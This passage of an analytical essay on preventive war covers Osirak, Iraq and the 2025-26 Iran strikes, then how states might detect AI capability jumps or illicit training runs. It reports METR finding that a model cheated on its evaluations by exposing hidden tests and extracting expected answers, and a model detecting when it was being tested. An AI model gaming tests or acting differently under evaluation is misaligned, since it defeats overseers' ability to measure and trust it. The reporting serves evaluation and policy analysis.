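A second search of the same quality that also found nothing would lower the chance to about 6 per cent, but only if it did not share the first one's blind spots, such as a tunnel nobody knows about.

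### A rival that chooses whether to arm

The 30 per cent was a fixed guess, but State B decides whether to arm, and it knows that State A may strike. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, modelled this in "Known Unknowns" (2014). In their model, the rival first decides whether to invest in a weapon. The stronger state, which may or may not detect the investment, then chooses between war and peace. Because the investment takes time to pay off, the stronger state has a chance to attack before the balance of power shifts.

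Suppose State A is stronger and State B may be developing a weapon. If a preventive war would hurt State A more than the shift in power, it tolerates the weapon. If war would hurt it less and detection is likely enough, State B expects State A to catch it, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. War becomes possible when the shift would be large and State B can easily hide its investment. State B would gamble on arming in secret if State A never struck without evidence. But if State A always struck, State B would have no reason to arm, and State A would then have no reason to strike. Both states therefore have to be somewhat unpredictable, and State A sometimes attacks after finding no evidence of a weapons programme.

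Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. State A's figures show why. State A is willing to strike without evidence only if the chance of a hidden programme reaches its threshold, and State B arms just often enough to keep the chance at that level. If a strike would do State A less harm, the threshold is lower, which deters State B from arming as often. The chance of detection in the table remains 60 per cent.

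| State A's loss from a strike | Threshold | How often State B arms | Strikes without evidence that hit an unarmed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 95% |

In the bottom row, the threat of a strike deters State B so well that nearly all the strikes without evidence are mistakes. A government in this model can strike by mistake without being foolish or dishonest, because both sides calculate correctly but State A can't see what State B has done.

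The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to treat even a 1 per cent chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. With State A's figures, acting at 1 per cent makes sense only if the strike brings a loss of 1. A government that consistently acted at that level would be wrong about 99 times in 100. It would also need to be sure that the strike would really bring so small a loss.

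### Why a weak state might refuse inspectors

State B could end the uncertainty by letting inspectors in. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, explain why it might refuse even if inspections were always accurate. In their model, a small power doesn't know whether the leader of a big power is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove will not attack, and a hawk will attack regardless. An opportunist attacks if he learns that the small power is unarmed, but would rather not fight one that has advanced weapons. If an unarmed State B let inspectors in, an opportunist would learn that he could attack it safely.

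An armed State B may also keep its weapon secret. If it announced the weapon, State A might conclude that State B's leader is one of the few leaders who would share it with terrorists, and attack.

Uncertainty about whether a state is armed can reduce the spread of weapons. Suppose State B would face a 50 per cent chance of attack if everybody knew it was unarmed and a 10 per cent chance if everybody knew it was armed. An attack would bring it a loss of 100 without the weapon and 60 with it. Openly having the weapon cuts its expected loss from 50 to 6, a gain of 44. If nobody knows whether it is armed, and the chance of attack is 30 per cent either way, a secret weapon cuts the expected loss only from 30 to 18, a gain of 12, so State B has much less reason to build one.

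The drawback of ambiguity is that some opportunists will attack an armed state by mistake. In the model, a tough demand for inspections always raises the risk that State B will arm. Doves and hawks both prefer to leave its arsenal ambiguous, because they would rather State B did not arm and inspections would not change what they do. Only opportunists want inspections. The big power gains nothing from ambiguity if the weapon is so expensive that State B would not build it even when inspected, and Baliga and Sjöström do not claim that inspections are generally harmful.

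The model is most useful to State A for interpreting a refusal to admit inspectors. If 90 per cent of states with a secret programme would refuse, and 60 per cent of states without one would too, a refusal raises the chance of a programme only from 30 to 39 per cent. Analysts who assume that an innocent state has nothing to hide will estimate a much higher chance.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Israel claimed self-defence, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq never got a nuclear weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, thanked Israel for the strike, which he said had made the war easier.

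The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer judged the strike less favourably in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011). Iraqi scientists had been working toward the ability to make a bomb before 1981, but she found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. It had to rely on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor, and it was badly run, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. International inspectors and French technicians had visited Osirak, but they knew very little about the secret work until Iraq lost the Gulf War.

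Israel's strike on Osirak probably both hindered Iraq's weapons programme and made Iraq more determined to pursue it. Nobody can say what would have happened if Israel had left the reactor alone, and a working reactor might have tempted Saddam to seek a bomb anyway. But Israel was also lucky that Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which brought on the war that exposed the programme.

State A's calculation assumed that one strike would permanently keep State B from having the weapon. If an attack on an innocent State B has a 30 per cent chance of driving it to build the weapon in secret, the loss from a mistaken strike rises from 20 to 50, and State A's threshold rises from 20 to 38 per cent. If a strike on a real programme also merely delays it, so that half the loss from the weapon remains, the threshold rises to about 63 per cent.

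The Israeli attack on al-Kibar, a reactor in eastern Syria, is the strongest example for supporters of such strikes. In 2007 American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme because they could not find the other facilities a weapon would need. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it for that reason, and Israel bombed it that September. Syria cleared the site, did not retaliate and is not known to have built another reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. The strike may not be the only reason Syria did not rebuild, because the president later lost control of much of the country in a civil war.

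### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. UN inspectors returned in November after four years away. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later.

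The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had told his inner circle the truth, but he "flatly rejected" a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, according to a study quoted by Baliga and Sjöström, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. He was worried about Iran as well as the United States.

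Even an analyst who had been 70 per cent confident that Iraq had a nuclear programme should have been less than 50 per cent confident by March, when the inspectors had found nothing, if the inspections had a 60 per cent chance of finding a programme that existed. But many officials took the clean results as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things. The same kind of fixed belief had misled analysts before surprise attacks, and in this case it led officials to see a threat that didn't exist.

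Better use of the evidence might not have prevented the invasion. A government willing to attack at a probability of 20 per cent would have attacked whether the estimate was 48 or 70 per cent. American leaders expected a short war, and Debs and Monteiro, who use Iraq as their main example, argue that a war with low expected losses was worth fighting to prevent a possibly large shift in power, even without conclusive evidence. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Supporters of the invasion reply that Saddam meant to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, which the Survey Group also found. But that was a reason to continue the sanctions and inspections, which were working.

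### Iran in June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She added that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), that level is a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and the stock is enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

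Israel described the danger as much closer. In *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, Karnavas cites reports that Israeli intelligence thought Iran was months from being able to produce a weapon, which he calls urgent but not immediate. An article in JUSTICE that defends the attack claims Iran was "perilously close" to several warheads. The Israeli assessment differed from Gabbard's partly because she was describing what Iran had decided, while the Israelis were describing how fast it could produce a weapon if it decided otherwise, and Iran could have stayed a few months from a bomb for years without building one.

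On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency was due to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the next day. Israel started bombing that morning. American negotiators were to meet the Iranians on the 15th, so Israel struck just before two events that might have provided new information. Israel's ambassador in Washington said that Iran did not intend to give up the programme. If Israel was sure of that, neither event could have changed its decision. Schmitt also points out that Iran was probably less on guard while the talks continued.

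The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and President Trump announced that the sites had been "obliterated". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that Iran's programme had been delayed by a few months. The CIA's director said that rebuilding key sites would take years, and the Pentagon eventually estimated the delay at one to two years. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well.

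It is unclear what happened to the uranium. The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's stock since the attack, though its guidelines call for checking such material every month. The Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites that autumn, then stopped carrying out the arrangement after the UN restored sanctions.

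Losing inspectors can offset much of a strike's benefit. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that State B will try to build a weapon, and inspectors would detect nine attempts in ten. Bombing halves the chance to 15 per cent, but State B expels the inspectors, and State A can detect only two attempts in ten by satellite. In 100 such cases, bombing cuts the number of attempts from 30 to 15 but raises the number that go undetected from 3 to 12. Whether State A is safer depends on what it could have done about the 27 attempts that inspectors would have detected.

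### The war of 2026

By February 2026 Iran and the United States were negotiating again. On the 27th the Associated Press described a new IAEA report in which satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. Without access to the sites, the agency could not tell what the activity was for. Iran might have been moving uranium to a secret plant, or clearing rubble. Talks the day before had produced no deal, but the IAEA described the negotiations as continuing.

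The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Marine Link's *US legal advisor says Iran war justified because of Tehran's "aggression"* (2026). In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that Iran had greatly expanded its missile production to shield an effort to rebuild its nuclear programme, and that it had refused to negotiate in good faith. The missile claim is a last-chance argument, since more missiles would have made a later strike harder. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that Washington had to act before Israel attacked and Iran retaliated against American forces.

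Officials reported little evidence that Iran was rebuilding. Gabbard wrote to a congressional committee in 2026 that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability since the June strikes. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told the Security Council on 27 October that his agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged sites. It adds that most experts had thought Iran was years from a weapon.

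Grossi's finding is strong evidence about the bombed plants, which satellites can watch, but much weaker about other sites. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Critics of the war can fairly say that the government showed no sign of a revived programme, but not that inspectors have ruled one out.

The American legal case also changed. In an April memorandum reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because its and Israel's armed conflict with Iran had never ended. He added in a note that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack comes before the enemy has the weapon. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*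 (2026) also defends the strikes, but concedes that a large share of legal scholars consider them unlawful. Rubinstein's argument would remove most of the protection that the imminence requirement offers, because two hostile states with a history of clashes could each claim that their old conflict was still going on and bomb the other's suspected programme without showing that an attack was near.

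Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, telling the IAEA that they could not return while Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November that Iran had built sites underground because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran also claims that the United States could use inspectors' data to choose targets (*War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from ABNA24, a partisan Iranian outlet). Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents the visits. Iran's reasons would suit a government with something to hide, but one that had been bombed twice and had nothing to hide might give the same reasons. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret programme than it would have been before June 2025.

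By the start of December the war had lasted nine months. American ships were blockading Iran's ports, Iran refused to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until they left, and Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. His party had lost the Senate in November, a loss that Vice-President JD Vance blamed on the war. Trump said he would do it again because Iran "cannot be allowed to have a nuclear weapon" (JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026)).

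Supporters can point out that Iran has no known nuclear weapon and no known working enrichment plant, and that it had enriched uranium far beyond any peaceful need. Critics answer that it had no weapon before the strikes either, and that inspectors then knew where the uranium was. On the evidence so far, the strikes have delayed Iran's programme, but nobody outside Iran can say by how long. Israel has been pressing for more strikes. IBC World News' *Trump delays decision on new Iran strikes* reports that Trump has put off the decision until after 1 January. Unless Iran readmits the inspectors first, he will have to decide without knowing where the 440 kilograms of uranium are.

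## What counts as warning of an AI capability jump or unauthorised training run

Until June 2025, inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and test how far it had been enriched. Nobody has an equivalent measure for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose State A hears that a company in State B has made a startling advance. The report might point to a capability jump, in which an AI system's abilities rise much faster than the earlier trend, or to an unauthorised training run. In a training run, a developer produces a model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run is unauthorised if it breaches a treaty, a law, a licence or the developer's own rules.

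State A's analysts should split such a report into four questions, because evidence that helps with one often says little about the others.

| Question | What an outsider can observe | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large training run under way? | Chip purchases, power draw, satellite images of data centres | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and who controls them |
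| What can the resulting model do? | Published results, tests of released models, stolen documents | What unreleased models can do, and whether test scores carry over to real work |
| Does any rule forbid the run? | Laws, licences, company policies, an occasional leak | Whether the developer kept to the rule, which only its own records may show |
| What will the owner do with the model? | Military contracts, staff moving to secret work, speeches, intercepted orders | Plans that the owner has hidden or has not yet made |

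News that State B has bought 100,000 chips is only indirect evidence that it is about to gain a decisive military lead. Suppose State A is 80 per cent sure that the chips are training a large model. It thinks such a run has a 30 per cent chance of producing a capability jump, and that State B would then be 25 per cent likely to use the model against State A. The chance of all three is 6 per cent. Whether a rule forbids the run affects how other governments would judge State A's response, but not how dangerous the model is, so it doesn't change this estimate.

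### Signs of a large training run

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that governments can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. They can do this because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the world's advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and because large data centres take a lot of construction and electricity.

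Finding out who is using a data centre, and for what, is harder. Brundage notes that one country may operate a data centre inside another, and cites a newspaper report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round American limits on chip sales. Power draw offers a clue, since customers' use of a model tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run continues all night. But much training now works by trial and error, and during that stage the chips generate answers, as they do for customers.

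Changes in where researchers work and what they publish can also be a warning. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. State B's AI researchers might stop publishing or move to a government institute. But leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so their silence is much weaker evidence than the physicists' was.

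A spy inside the company could tell State A when a training run began and what the company hoped it would achieve. The spy could also steal the test results, though the company itself may not know how to interpret them.

### One model, three horizons

In June METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access, including to the model's raw written reasoning. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

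| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the last figure, 270 hours, to nearly seven working weeks. It is about 24 times the first figure. An intelligence service that stole only the 270-hour figure would think it had found a capability jump.

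METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. This approach is sensible when progress is ordinary, but a tester who relies on the trend will be slow to notice a departure from it.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent, and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human completion times behind the estimates could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the rate at which horizons double. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any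 single estimate, which is usually where an alarm about a new model starts.

METR published its newest results on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have time horizons of about a working week, and that these horizons double every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

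OpenAI's results with its own agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, look less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. His comparison isn't exact, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the models improve. Still, depending on which source they read, State A's analysts could report a horizon of a week or report that agents usually fail at tasks that take a person a few hours.

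A low test score can also mislead, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship model shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested than its predecessor.

### When one benchmark leaps

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. By late July the record was 30 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

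The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, which barely departed from its trend. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

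Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score on one test. Suppose a test gives credit for a task only if the model gets 20 steps in a row right. A model that gets each step right 77 per cent of the time will pass about 0.5 per cent of the tasks. One that gets each step right 97.7 per cent of the time will pass about 63 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 uses a different scoring rule, but the score on any hard test can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

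The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. A developer can also raise a model's score more than its general ability by training it on problems that resemble a famous test.

A leap on one benchmark is weaker evidence of a general jump if analysts pick out that benchmark after seeing the results. Suppose they follow 50 benchmarks, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaping in any half-year without a general jump. The chance that at least one leaps is 92 per cent, so a leap somewhere is almost no evidence of a general jump. If they had chosen one benchmark in advance, and it had a 50 per cent chance of leaping during a general jump, a leap on it would multiply the odds of a general jump by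 ten.

Leaps on several different kinds of tests deserve more attention. GPT-6 Astra also did unexpectedly well on tasks it had to finish without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a study that used data up to April 2026, had predicted that models would manage tasks of about 30 minutes without written reasoning by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, but the estimate is rough because the model can do nearly all the tasks in the set. Two leaps are better evidence of a general jump than one, but such a jump should also have moved Epoch's index well off its trend.

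### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Epoch's index can only cover models that somebody has tested and reported. METR went beyond reported results in the autumn of 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They used internal test scores and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

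METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

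Much of this was invisible from outside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. METR was also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up, so an analyst counting State B's chips would have missed a change of this kind.

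In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company considered it plausible that it had passed that point, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR says that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. If invited experts with internal data can't tell a modest acceleration from a tripling, State A's spies are unlikely to do better.

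### Unauthorised by whom?

No treaty limits the size or purpose of a training run, so State A can't yet accuse State B of breaking an agreement, whereas the IAEA's board could accuse Iran of doing so.

Existing laws mostly require AI developers to report their work rather than get permission for it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and must then assess and reduce the risks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, but not for models that never leave the laboratory. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January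 2025. OpenAI argues that governments should also make laboratories publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

No major AI power requires a licence to train a model, but the United States requires one to export its most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that trained a model on smuggled chips might benefit from a breach of American law without breaking Chinese law.

The remaining source of warning is the developers' own rules. OpenAI, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But companies can rewrite these rules, and Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. An employee or an AI agent could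 also start an unapproved training run. OpenAI says its agents succeed at launching training runs 35 per cent of the time. Outsiders would probably learn of an unapproved run only if the company told them.

A secret run by State B's own government might therefore alarm State A more than any other and still break none of these rules.

### Checking a limit on training

A treaty could change this by setting a limit that inspectors can check. Brundage proposes a system based on chip tracking and modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. Each method he and others discuss would detect something different.

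| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips from the factory onward | Large purchases, and chips that go missing | What the owner does with them |
| Chips that answer a timed signal | Chips that have moved to another country | Chips whose owner has disconnected them |
| Power and heat readings | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and the purpose of known ones |
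| Inspection of training records | A run above the limit on declared chips | A run on chips nobody declared |

The timed signal works because data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to inspect training records. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would test whether that record could have produced the saved copies. Inspectors would only need to check a sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that had. But the scheme depends on tracking chips well enough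 that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

A hidden site's minimum size depends on the limit. The table assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
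| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A satellite should find the site in the bottom row fairly easily, but the one in the top row would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer chips would make all four sites smaller.

Spreading a run over several sites would make it harder still to find. In 2025 Epoch sketched a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart and judged it feasible. Epoch was addressing the shortage of power at any one site, not concealment, and a network that large would be conspicuous. Small runs are more worrying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to monitor any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. A cluster of exactly that size would be exempt from monitoring and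 take about five years to reach the limit, but 18 of them, linked efficiently, could reach it in a little over three months.

A fixed limit also weakens with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ run with 10²⁵ operations a little over two years later. Developers could then train the models the treaty was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit, and inspectors might find no violation.

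### Arnold's objection to deterrence

States have no such inspections now and must rely on what they can find out on their own. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is too little to support Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A government that sees a rival stockpiling chips might sabotage a project that was only a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a new design that needs few chips, and discover too late that the rival has pulled ahead.

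Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. The company said it achieved high performance with much less equipment than American developers used, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, that a dozen or more laboratories with many sites are hard to watch, and that a rival may spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Spying could also raise tension, since an agent who monitors a rival's progress can steal its methods.

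DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks. The company had released a preview of its reasoning model two months earlier and published a detailed account of the underlying model in December, and officials could have examined both. Their surprise resembles the failures that Kam and Betts described, in which people had evidence available but didn't expect what it pointed to or didn't act on it.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, answers Arnold directly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with or without MAIM. They also argue that a state could not easily protect its most advanced data centres from attack by putting them underground, because they are too large and too hot, that most laboratories have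 poor security, and that AI would probably take months or years, not days, to improve itself to superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise thinks a rival would probably have time to notice, given how steady progress has been, but adds that a developer could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step looked like the moment to act.

The reply that every race has this problem is correct, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to carry out a threat. METR's findings at Anthropic support both sides. The acceleration took about a year, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation of a slow approach. But it did not come from faster growth in computing power, which outsiders can measure best, and METR's estimate became public only after the year was over. Arnold is therefore more convincing about what to watch than about how little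 time there will be. He proposes tracking algorithms, data methods, talent and energy as well as chips, and setting clear thresholds for action.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps, an American political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. During that time governments can't tell what AI their rivals have or how they would use it, so they assume the worst. Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer, provided rivals can follow it through published tests, computing use and disclosures about models. She also hopes AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival will interpret their actions.

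Brundage fears the speed of AI progress. He expects that companies and governments in a race will neglect safety, and predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The balance between states could then change within weeks or months. A government that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete evidence. During the Cold War, the two sides had years to develop hotlines, treaties and a shared understanding of deterrence.

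Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years at a normal pace, with a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a misjudgment leads to war. The total risk is about 10 per cent. If faster development cuts the period to two years and only doubles the yearly risk, to 1 per cent, the total falls to 2 per cent and Kreps is right. If the yearly risk rises to 10 per cent because nobody has time to check alarming reports, the total is 19 per cent and Brundage is right.

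The answer therefore depends on whether developers become more open as they speed up. Kreps assumes they will, while Brundage wants governments to bring this about through common standards and verification. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly supports each position. It gave METR access, although no law required it to, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redactions were partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because the details might show competitors how to speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

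## Whether to attack a rival's AI project, or wait

Suppose State A believes that a company in State B is close to building AI far more capable than State A's. No treaty forbids the work, State A has no inspectors there, and State B shows no sign of preparing an attack. State A can try to stop the project by sabotage or force, or it can keep watching. An attack would be preventive, and State A would be acting on weaker evidence than governments usually have about a suspected nuclear programme.

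### The belief in a decisive advantage

Let L be State A's loss if the project succeeds and State B uses the result against it, and let p be the chance that this happens if State A does nothing. An attack has an escalation cost of C, whether or not the fear was justified, and a chance q of preventing the loss. Waiting has an expected loss of pL. Attacking has an expected loss of C + p(1 − q)L, so it is better only if:

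p > C / (qL)

This is the earlier action threshold, adjusted for the chance that the attack fails. The table uses invented values of C = 40 and q = 0.3.

| Loss if State B's project succeeds (L) | Threshold for attacking |
|---|---|
| 100 | 133%, so never |
| 200 | 67% |
| 500 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |

On this scale, the loss from a surprise attack was 100. If AI would give State B no more advantage than a surprise attack would, State A should not attack even if it is certain about the project. If AI would let State B dominate State A permanently, a loss State A might put at 1,000, a 13 per cent chance is enough to justify attacking. Two advisers could therefore agree on all the intelligence about the project and still disagree about attacking, because only one of them believes AI would give State B a decisive advantage.

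In the earlier example, a large chip purchase meant a 6 per cent chance that State B would end up using an advanced model against State A. At 6 per cent, State A should attack only if L is above about 2,200. Nobody can check such a figure against past cases, because no state has gained that kind of advantage from AI.

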